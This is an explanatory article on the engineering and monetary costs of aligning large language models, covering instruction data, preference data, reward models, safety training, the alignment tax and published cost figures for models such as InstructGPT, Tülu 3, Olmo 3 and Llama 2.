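# The engineering costs of alignment: instruction data, preference data, reward models, safety policies and evaluation

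## From a base model to an assistant, and what counts as a cost

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on trillions of words, mostly from the web, until it is good at guessing the next token (a word or a fragment of one). This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model will continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers train it to do these things in later rounds, together called post-training. People who do this work use "alignment" to mean getting the model to act as its users and makers intend. Alignment requires annotators, computing time and engineers, and published figures for its cost vary enormously, often because they cover different things.

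Post-training can teach a model to stop once it has answered. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two related models' responses to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush, but Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, then went on to other topics, including the governor of Florida, John McCain, a deadline in a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built by post-training on Llama 3.1, stopped after two sentences, one naming Bush and one giving his dates in office.

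### The components and their order

Five components go into the change: instruction data, preference data, a reward model, a safety policy and evaluation.

Instruction data consists of prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. Training on these pairs is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it uses the same next-token objective as pretraining. The fine-tuned model then writes two or more answers to each of a new set of prompts, and a person, or now often another model, records which answer is better. These records are preference data. Developers use them to train a reward model, which learns to score preferred answers above rejected ones and can then score new answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the fine-tuned model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

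A safety policy, the written rules for harmful or sensitive requests, applies throughout this sequence because it governs what annotators write and which responses they prefer. Teams also evaluate the model after each stage to decide which version to carry forward, and again before release.

Developers vary the order a good deal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Where a program can check the answer, as a unit test checks code, that program (a verifier) can replace the reward model. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 went through SFT on a little over 100,000 worked examples, a long stretch of RL, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and then more RL. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models for different domains and then using them as teachers to train one final model, a process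 called distillation. Each added stage needs its own data and tests.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full account of the sequence for a general-purpose assistant. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. To screen candidates, they measured how often each one agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, graded the answers each one wrote to delicate prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups each one felt able to judge. Those hired went through onboarding, followed written instructions that the researchers kept revising, and could ask the team questions in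 a shared chat room. Even so, two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

| Stage | What people supplied | Training prompts | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | – | – | 3,640 |
| SFT | Written answers | 12,725 | 4.9 |
| Reward model | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers per prompt | 33,207 | – |
| RL | No labels | 31,144 | 60 |

A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second, sustained for a day. SFT and RL together took 64.9 petaflop/s-days, about 1.8% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the cost of alignment was "modest relative to pretraining". They also found that their contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. At least on their customers' prompts, spending more on alignment improved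 the answers more than spending the same extra amount on a larger model.

The 1.8% covers only the training of the two large models. The conclusion about cost is meant to cover data collection and experimental runs too, but the argument has no figure for either. Around the turn of 2023, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5–20% of what it cost to develop GPT-3, counting the codebase, the hiring and managing of labellers, computing and researchers' effort. He calls this a guess, but he was one of the two leads of the InstructGPT team. His range is about three to eleven times the 1.8% for computing alone.

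The recipe also included little safety work. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, and the researchers asked them to favour truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The researchers left refusal training for later. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues considered perhaps its greatest limitation. The modest spending of 2022 therefore covered very little of what developers now call a safety policy. The written answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts the contractors wrote themselves and 88 for customers' prompts.

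The finding that alignment takes little compute relative to pretraining describes 2022, and the proportions have since changed. For DeepSeek R1, Lambert compares 147,000 GPU-hours of RL with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, about 5%. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour.) *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its own model family, puts post-training at roughly 9 of the 56 days it took to train the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Lambert once described post-training as drawing out abilities that the base model already has, which would explain why a small amount had a large effect. He now thinks that view probably holds only for lighter recipes, and no longer for frontier models with heavy RL.

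### Kinds of cost

Three distinctions do most of the work in making sense of a published price.

A contractor's fee for one written answer or one ranking is a price per item. Screening contractors, writing their instructions, building the labelling interface and writing the training code are fixed costs, which stay about the same whether the team collects a thousand items or a million. If the fixed cost is F, the price per item p and the number of items n, the average cost of an item is p + F/n. With an invented fixed cost of $200,000 and a fee of $5, the average is $25 at 10,000 items and $5.20 at a million. A vendor could therefore quote $5 and a laboratory report $25 for the same work, both accurately, because only the laboratory's figure includes the fixed cost.

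Leike also believed that most of InstructGPT's development cost would have been similar for a model ten times smaller or larger. On his figures, aligning a base model that cost a tenth as much as GPT-3 would cost between half and twice as much as the base model itself. These costs fall with repetition. The whole pipeline took his team about nine months the first time, and he estimated that they could make a pretty good model in three once they could reuse data and code.

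The cost per item also depends on what is counted as an item. Researchers made many of InstructGPT's 12,725 SFT prompts by attaching different sets of worked examples to the same instruction, so there were fewer distinct instructions than prompts. Each ranked prompt, however, contains several comparisons. A contractor who ranks four answers implicitly makes six pairwise comparisons, and one who ranks nine makes 36, so the 33,207 ranked prompts contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. For the same wage bill, the price per "preference" is therefore 6 to 36 times higher when counted by prompt than by comparison.

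The final run is the training run that produces the released model, while development compute is all the computing done beforehand on trial settings, comparisons of data mixtures and failed runs. A developer can describe the final run exactly and still leave out most of the computing.

The last distinction is between what a dataset originally cost and what it would cost to commission again. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, call the second figure replacement cost and estimate it for the training text of 64 language models. Developers had paid almost nothing for most of that text because they scraped it from the web. Kandpal and Raffel assumed that replacement writers would type 30 words a minute, with almost no pauses to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even then, the text would cost 10 to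 1,000 times as much as training the models did. The estimate is deliberately low. The same method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce before printing. Replacement cost is sensitive to assumptions about who does the writing, so a figure is hard to interpret without them.

They mostly discuss pretraining text, but the gap exists in alignment data too. Customers wrote all of InstructGPT's RL prompts and four fifths of the prompts for its reward model. They had typed them into OpenAI's test interface for their own purposes, under a notice that the company might train on them. OpenAI had to filter these prompts but did not have to commission them. A group with no customers would need to pay people to write prompts or find them elsewhere. OpenAI initially had a similar problem because users of the original GPT-3 seldom submitted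 instructions, so contractors wrote the prompts for the very first InstructGPT models.

### The alignment tax

In its narrow sense, "alignment tax" (or "safety tax") means a loss of performance on other tasks that comes with alignment training, rather than an expense. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as the drop in reasoning performance from before to after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. Other writers use the phrase more broadly. The Alignment Forum's *alignment tax* entry includes developer time and extra computing, and Leike distinguishes performance taxes from development taxes and delays to release. The narrow sense is more useful because money, labour and delay already have their own names.

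InstructGPT showed such a tax at first. After RL, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, on the HellaSwag test of commonsense sentence completion, and on French-to-English translation. The researchers then mixed some of the original pretraining text back into RL. This repaired most of the damage and lifted the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the model still lagged on translation and two of the reading tests. The 60 petaflop/s-days in the table are for this version, so part of that compute went toward reducing the tax.

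Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the loss part of its definition, which states that safety training will "inevitably" reduce general performance. It cites an experiment in which the safety dataset that made a reasoning model safer also reduced its ability more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the studies usually cited measure different things and do not justify assuming a loss. The second reading fits better, and "inevitably" is too strong, because alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. HellaSwag scores improved, and Leike mentions other cases.

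A performance tax can be converted into money, which may be why people confuse the two senses. Leike suggests measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs, each time it is used, to perform as well as it did before alignment. If it must write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. But this expense comes from use after release, so it should be counted separately from the cost of building the assistant.

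### One project, several prices

Olmo 3's developers published enough detail to show that correct cost figures for one model family can differ by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on what they include. The Olmo 3 report puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors at $2 per GPU-hour. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole family, including trials and failed runs, which comes to about $16.7 million at the same rate. It also gives 7,128 GPU-hours, or roughly $14,000, for the final post-training runs specific to the 32-billion-parameter instruction-following assistant.

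None of the three includes salaries, or the 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip used to generate synthetic training data. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that research and development staff account for 29–49% of the full development cost of the frontier models it examines in detail when their equity is included, and 19–33% when it is not. The hourly rate for hardware is also a choice. Cloud rental prices probably overstate what large developers pay, since most of them own their processors or have private rental deals.

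These qualifications get lost when prices are cited elsewhere. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1 and $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, in the same column of a table. The MiniMax figure covers only RL, as stated in the table, while the Olmo figure covers training from the start of pretraining. The $2.75 million is also the price of Olmo 3, not Olmo 3.1. The developers made version 3.1 by continuing RL for another 21 days on 224 processors, which adds about $226,000 at the same rate.

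## Instruction data: example prompts and answers

OpenAI first trained InstructGPT on fewer than 13,000 records of instruction data, each a prompt paired with a human-written answer to imitate. Open training recipes now use around a million records, and other models write most of the answers. By 2023 a researcher could buy a model-written answer for less than one US cent, though that price excludes nearly all the cost of building the model that wrote it.

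### The SFT loss

During SFT the model receives a prompt x and has to predict the answer token by token. For an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Training changes the model's parameters so as to lower L. Unlike in pretraining, the sum covers only the answer. Developers mask the prompt, as Lambert explains, so that the model learns to write responses and doesn't learn to write users' questions.

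For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the example answer might have three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and a marker that ends the answer. If the base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25) = −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The model is fairly likely to answer "Paris" but tends to keep writing afterwards, so the end marker contributes 1.39 of the loss. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.26.

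Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Had the record said "Lyon", the same training would have made "Lyon" more likely.

When answers differ in length, developers also have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose a batch holds a 10-token answer with a total loss of 20 and a 190-token answer with a total loss of 190. Dividing the whole loss by all 200 tokens gives 1.05. Averaging the loss within each answer and then across the two gives 1.5, and each token of the short answer then weighs 19 times as much as a token of the long one. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, the Allen Institute for AI's account of its post-training recipe, traced a puzzling performance gap largely to this difference. A standard software library switched from the first method to the second when it processed a batch in pieces. They fixed the problem by summing the loss without dividing. The hours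 engineers spend finding such a fault are not included in the price of a dataset.

### Paying for prompts and paying for answers

The prompt and the answer in a record can come from different sources at very different prices. In most projects the answer costs more, because the person writing it has to know the subject and write well.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, avoided that expense by using human-written web text as the answers. They fine-tuned a model on a small seed set, then had it write an instruction that each text would answer and select the best of the resulting pairs. They trained a stronger model on those pairs. After two rounds, their version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, beat all other LLaMA-based models on a public leaderboard, excluding those trained on another model's outputs.

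Prompts are easy to copy, but clearing them for use takes work, most of which is a fixed cost. The Tülu 3 team started with 23.3 million prompts, 22 million of them from a single mathematics set. They traced licences by hand because many public datasets are compilations of other datasets. They rejected ShareGPT, a popular collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, because the users had never agreed to its use for training. They also removed prompts that overlapped with their test questions, including 11.3% of one mathematics set.

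### Answers from people

Paid writers usually supplied the examples at first. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta decided that a few tens of thousands of high-quality examples were enough for SFT. As a hypothetical example, 25,000 answers that took half an hour each at $20 an hour would cost $250,000 in wages, before any screening or checking.

Other groups got their examples without hiring writers. The software company Databricks asked its own employees to write the roughly 15,000 examples for Dolly, so it paid for them through salaries and had no separate annotation bill. OpenAssistant relied on unpaid volunteers, though such a project still needs people to run it and sort the results. Lambert and colleagues list 88,838 OpenAssistant prompts and used 7,132 of them. They also used 9,500 examples from No Robots, which expert workers wrote. According to Lambert, human datasets of about that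 size were state of the art soon after the release of ChatGPT. Large synthetic sets have since overtaken them for most tasks.

### Answers from models

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Self-Instruct* that a team could build instruction data with little human writing. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. They then gave GPT-3, a base model, lists of eight instructions to continue. Six instructions in each list came from people and two from the model's earlier output. GPT-3 also wrote the inputs and answers. A filter discarded any new instruction that overlapped too heavily with an existing one.

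The process yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances for about $600 in fees to OpenAI, or 0.7 cents an instance. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them cost another $338. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 answers and judged only 58% correct. The training still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks, measured by word overlap with a reference answer, from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT. The base model could hardly follow instructions before, so even flawed examples taught it a lot about what a response should look like.

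In a further experiment, a later InstructGPT model rewrote all the answers while the prompts stayed the same. The model trained on the new set did 10% better in human ratings. Adding more of the original data had helped little beyond about 16,000 instructions, so at that point better answers improved the model more than extra prompts did.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model from the start. The Stanford team gave the same 175 seed tasks to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had already been through post-training, and obtained 52,000 examples for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took three hours on eight processors and cost under $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

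The five student authors did the judging themselves, on single-turn prompts, and acknowledged that the test was limited. Alpaca made up facts more often than its teacher model, and wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The team had not designed adequate safety measures, and it barred commercial use. It later took the public demo offline, partly because its content filters were not good enough. The $600 therefore paid for an assistant's style of answering and almost none of the safety work or testing that a product needs.

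### Current instruction sets

Tülu 3 shows how far practice had moved by late 2024. Its SFT set has 939,344 examples.

| Category | Examples | Share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% | Problems and solutions from GPT-4o; public mathematics sets |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% | A public coding set; Python problems from GPT-4o |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% | Real users' conversations with GPT-4; No Robots; OpenAssistant |
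| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 11.8% | Mostly synthetic harmful and harmless requests |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% | Older language tasks; scientific text; tables |
| Many languages | 100,000 | 10.6% | Aya, a public multilingual set |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3.2% | GPT-4o, from 33 hand-written examples |

No Robots and OpenAssistant, the expert and volunteer sets, supply less than 2% of the total. The team generally kept answers written by a person or a leading model, and had GPT-4o replace those written by weaker models. To keep GPT-4o from repeating the same few problems, they asked it to write each problem with a particular persona in mind, chosen from a list of about 250,000.

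Lambert and colleagues then removed parts of the set and retrained their 8-billion-parameter model. Without the mathematics data, its score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the safety data, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. Most of these gains are specific to one skill, so a developer who wants seven kinds of behaviour has to find, clean and test data for each. This is much of the reason the set is so large.

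The computing is cheap by comparison. The final SFT run took 192 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3,200 for the 70-billion one. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate in the Olmo 3 report, those runs cost $384 and $6,400. The team trained the larger model three times with different random seeds, got average scores between 70.0 and 72.6, and kept the best. The three runs cost about $19,200, not counting the many earlier trials of other data mixtures.

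For its successor, Olmo 3, the Allen Institute built two SFT sets under the name Dolci. Dolci Think contains synthetic examples with a long chain of reasoning before the answer, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation. Dolci Instruct trains a model to answer directly, and adds examples of function calling, in which the model uses outside software to get information or perform an action. *Olmo 3* also describes mixing instruction data and reasoning traces into a late phase of pretraining, to prepare the base model for later training. Some instruction data is therefore now part of the pretraining budget and isn't included in a count of SFT examples.

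### Is a little good data enough?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) make a serious argument in *LIMA* that sets of this size are unnecessary. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference data and no RL. They took 750 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, adapted 50 from an existing research dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They used widely varied prompts but kept the answers to one helpful style.

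On 300 prompts, human raters judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time and text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The paper explains this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Under this hypothesis, alignment only teaches the model which format to use with users, so a small set of examples should be enough.

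The supporting experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to 16-fold made no difference, but adding 30 example conversations raised LIMA's share of excellent replies in longer exchanges from 45% to 76%.

A thousand examples can still take a lot of work to produce. The 200 answers that the researchers wrote averaged 334 tokens, or roughly 250 words. At the 30 words a minute that Kandpal and Raffel assume for their replacement writers, typing them would take about 28 hours. Yet Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the mental effort of composing such examples, which is hard to scale. The small set also left gaps in safety. With 13 safety examples in training, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30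 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

The experiment on quantity also added only one kind of data, from one site, and ChatGPT graded the results for helpfulness. This grading could not have detected a gain in arithmetic. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on 1,000 LIMA examples with training on 1,000 examples from a specific task. The task-specific examples produced much higher accuracy. But when GPT-4o judged the answers to the arithmetic problems, it favoured the LIMA-trained model, even though many of that model's answers were wrong. A preference test can therefore make a small dataset of stylish answers look sufficient when it isn't.

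Later experience has been similar. When the Tülu 3 team trained on growing fractions of their mixture, average scores kept rising up to the full set. Scores on GSM8K rose sharply, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell. Lambert puts the useful amount at about a million prompts, with quickly diminishing returns after that. He accepts that small, focused sets work well for chat, but rejects the hypothesis itself, because base models trained with RL on mathematics problems learn to reason at length and then improve on a broad range of reasoning tests, which a change of format doesn't easily explain.

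LIMA showed that a strong base model can learn an assistant's tone and layout from very few examples. Skill in mathematics, coding or handling malicious requests takes more data of the right kind, and examples in those categories have enlarged SFT datasets since.

### Does imitation teach more than style?

Alpaca's near-tie with its teacher led many people to think that open models could catch up with closed ones simply by copying their answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, drawn from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and a public collection of its answers.

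Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models were no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20, its imitation version 15 and ChatGPT 31.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered again. In one of the researchers' examples, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain a technical point with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct while the imitation model's is wrong throughout. Crowdworkers who lacked the relevant knowledge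 or the time to check tended to miss such errors.

In the same paper, Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation worked quite well on a narrow task, although broad imitation had failed. They had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, more than halfway to ChatGPT's. The imitation models also became less toxic because they copied ChatGPT's refusals of objectionable requests. The researchers concluded that a team with a strong enough base model could use imitation to avoid paying for annotation.

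Reasoning models have since provided a much larger test. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, including a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. *Olmo 3* gives scores for this model and for Alibaba's own assistant of the same size and generation:

| Test | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 32B trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.7 | 70.3 |
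| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 24.1 | 69.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| AlpacaEval (preference in chat) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The two models had different post-training throughout, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the differences are very large and are the reverse of those seen in 2023. The distilled model is far better at solving problems and much less pleasing in chat, while its factual recall has hardly changed.

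The objection therefore applies more narrowly. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers is a poor way to add facts, and the 2023 result still holds on that point. But a written chain of reasoning contains the steps as well as the answer, and a capable base model can learn to carry out such steps on new problems. This fits the earlier finding on narrow imitation and the warning that the quality of the base model matters most.

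### The teacher's bill

Distilled data is cheap because someone else has already paid to train the teacher model. Alpaca's $500 covered the fee for running text-davinci-003 on 52,000 requests. OpenAI had paid to pretrain that model and train it on human feedback, and Meta had paid to pretrain the LLaMA model that was then trained on its outputs. A provider can spread such costs over all its customers, so the price of one small order includes very little of them.

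Published figures put the computing cost of training R1, the teacher, at roughly $5.9 million, excluding salaries and failed runs. That includes $5.576 million for its base model, DeepSeek V3, as quoted in *Olmo 3*, and about $294,000 for 147,000 GPU-hours of RL at $2 an hour. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on its 939,344 examples cost about $6,400 in computing, or about 1/900 as much. A student of R1 would cost more than Tülu 3 because reasoning traces are longer than ordinary answers, but it would still cost far less than R1.

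A team that can buy or download a teacher's answers should budget for the smaller figure, plus its own filtering and testing, if the provider's terms allow such use. The larger figure is the relevant one for producing the data without a teacher. Teams that run the teacher themselves pay more of the cost directly, as with the millions of chip-hours used to generate Olmo 3's synthetic data.

Self-Instruct came closest to avoiding this dependence, because GPT-3 generated its own training data and the only earlier expense was the base model. Even so, the easiest way to improve the data was to have a better-trained model rewrite the answers. Gudibande and colleagues add that a student model trained by imitation picks up the teacher model's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and that the teacher's ability roughly limits the student's.

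## Preference data from human annotators

Models now write most instruction data, but leading laboratories still pay people to compare answers. Academic work often finds model labels about as useful as human ones, yet Lambert reports that much of the industry sees human preference data as a major technical advantage. Published prices for one comparison range from about 10 cents to $20. Annotators disagree so often that a buyer may need several judgements to get one usable record.

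### Rankings and ratings

A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the annotator preferred. In a conversation, the prompt includes all the earlier turns. Developers call the preferred answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". The chosen answer need not be correct. If both answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, the annotator can pick the one with fewer mistakes, and the model can still learn from that choice.

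A ranking puts answers in order, while a rating scores one answer by itself, for example 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. Most developers train on rankings. They usually also ask annotators how strong their preference is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows a tie. Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one answer.

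Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one, but this loses some detail. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same pairs of answers for Nvidia. The preferences correlated closely with the differences in scores (0.90), but annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

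The format also changes the unit in which a price is quoted. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had four workers rank each of 500 pairs of answers and four rate each answer. The resulting 2,000 rankings and 4,000 ratings cost $1,000, which is about 17 cents per judgement or, at 12 judgements per pair, $2 per pair. The workers earned $18 an hour, so if the whole sum went on wages, each judgement took about 33 seconds.

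### Judging and writing

Most people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, and Lambert considers this one of the main reasons preference data works so well. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open-weight models, adds two arguments. First, annotators vary a lot as writers, and a model trained on their answers also learns from the worst ones. They vary less when they compare answers. Second, the skill of the best annotators limits what a model can learn from written answers, but annotators who compare answers can reward one that none of them would have thought of.

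Many on Meta's team initially favoured written examples. They changed their minds partly because they checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own. The team stopped buying written answers at 27,540 and went on to collect more than 50 times as many comparisons.

Judging an answer is easier than writing one only when the annotator can see what is wrong. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers. The workers still often chose answers with broken web links, which a single click would have revealed. For a specialist question, a reliable judge may need almost as much knowledge as the writer, in which case judging saves much less effort.

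### On-policy data

Preference data also goes out of date. Developers want it to be on-policy, meaning that annotators compare answers from the model in training or a close relative of it. A reward model learns to distinguish between the kinds of answer in its training data. After a round of RL, the assistant writes different and usually better answers, and a reward model trained on the old comparisons is worse at ranking them. Meta's team warned that this can quickly reduce a reward model's accuracy, so they collected new comparisons with the latest model before each new round of training. By contrast, developers train a base model directly on instruction data, so they can buy it months ahead.

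Anthropic similarly gave crowdworkers a new model roughly every week for about five weeks, and collected 22,000 comparisons from these models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants trained with the fresh data. The fresh comparisons might have helped simply by adding to the total, so Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with the amount of data held fixed. They caution that the crowdworkers probably got better during the project.

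Collecting fresh data requires a live model that annotators can talk to, which adds to the cost. At one stage, Anthropic's system usually generated 16 candidate answers for each reply and used a preference model to pick which ones to show. The annotators said this slowed them down, and Anthropic raised their pay.

It is less clear how fresh the data has to be, and Lambert admits that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its mixture and saw no harm from them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Nvidia dataset with answers from 17 models, and reward models trained on it set records on two public tests. But public tests don't measure how well a reward model guides a particular assistant. Most likely, old comparisons lose value gradually, and lose most of it for a model that has changed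 a lot.

### A vendor contract

Most developers buy comparisons from companies that recruit and manage annotators, such as Scale AI. Lambert's book chapter *Preference Data* describes how such a purchase usually goes.

A buyer of preference data must first find a vendor with available workers, which is harder for a small or unknown customer. Vendors often discount the first batches to win business. The buyer's lawyers also need to read the vendor's standard terms, which often forbid publishing the data.

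Buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, usually in a long document that sets priorities and covers difficult cases. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia asked annotators to set aside prompts containing personal information, score each answer on five scales, justify the helpfulness scores in writing, and explain their final preference in a sentence or two. Annotators could use a search engine but not a chatbot. Some choices remain unsettled, such as whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the replies. Someone who does both may reward flattery, but splitting the work prevents a conversation from continuing in real time.

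The vendor then schedules the work. Buyers have to book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead, and can't easily postpone if a later version of their model would give more useful data. By the start date they need the model online and their training code and tests ready, so that they can tell the vendor what to change while there is still time.

A typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. Lambert puts the price of a fairly small contract at around $500,000. The buyer uses the early batches for calibration. It checks the comparisons, trains on them and corrects the instructions, and it expects to discard more of this data than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

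A team buying preference data for the first time may not have its training working when the comparisons start arriving, and has to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

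Suppose a team pays $500,000 for 100,000 comparisons, or $5 each, delivered in six equal batches. If the team discards the first batch and half of the second, 75,000 comparisons remain, and each has effectively cost $6.67. If the model then changes so much that only the last two batches are still useful, the cost per useful comparison rises to $15.

### Llama 2's preference data

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. According to Lambert, they came in 14 stages, an average of about 100,000 per stage, which is as many as the whole contract in the example above. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. For the safety data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and recorded whether each answer was safe.

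The usual cost figures for Llama 2's preference data come from Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, not from Meta. He first estimated about $20 million. Days later, in *Llama 2 follow-up*, he lowered this to about $8 million because he had confused prompts with turns and had not accounted for the dataset's average of 3.9 turns per conversation.

| Assumed bill | Per comparison | Per conversation |
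|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $14.10 | $55 |
| $8 million | $5.64 | $22 |

The last column assumes one comparison at every turn, which would make about 364,000 conversations.

The corrected figure of $8 million is still rough, because $20 million divided by four is $5 million and the correction doesn't explain the difference. Lambert has also revised his view of the wider costs. In 2023 he expected the whole Llama 2 project to have cost $20–45 million. In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, he put post-training alone at about $10–20 million, including staff. At $8 million, the comparisons would account for between 40% and 80% of that post-training budget.

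### Why prices differ so much

Length explains part of the range. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates the price of a human comparison from Google Cloud's rate for labelling text, about 11 cents for every 50 words. At that rate, a comparison with 304 words to read costs 67 cents, and one of Llama 2's examples, which averaged about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, would cost $1.32. The estimate of $5.64 is more than four times that. Part of the gap may come from writing prompts and holding a conversation, which a rate for classifying text doesn't include.

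Harder tasks cost more because they take longer and need specialists, who charge more per hour. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. A Scale AI price quotation that Lambert reproduced in Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* lists basic instructions as fairly cheap and a scientific report as extremely expensive, but he couldn't tell whether the prices were per response or per conversation.

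Labelling each pair more than once multiplies its price. *HRLAIF* (2024), a Chinese study of AI feedback, reports that human labelling cost ¥6.3 per pair, about 88 cents at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Three annotators judged each pair, so each judgement cost about 29 cents.

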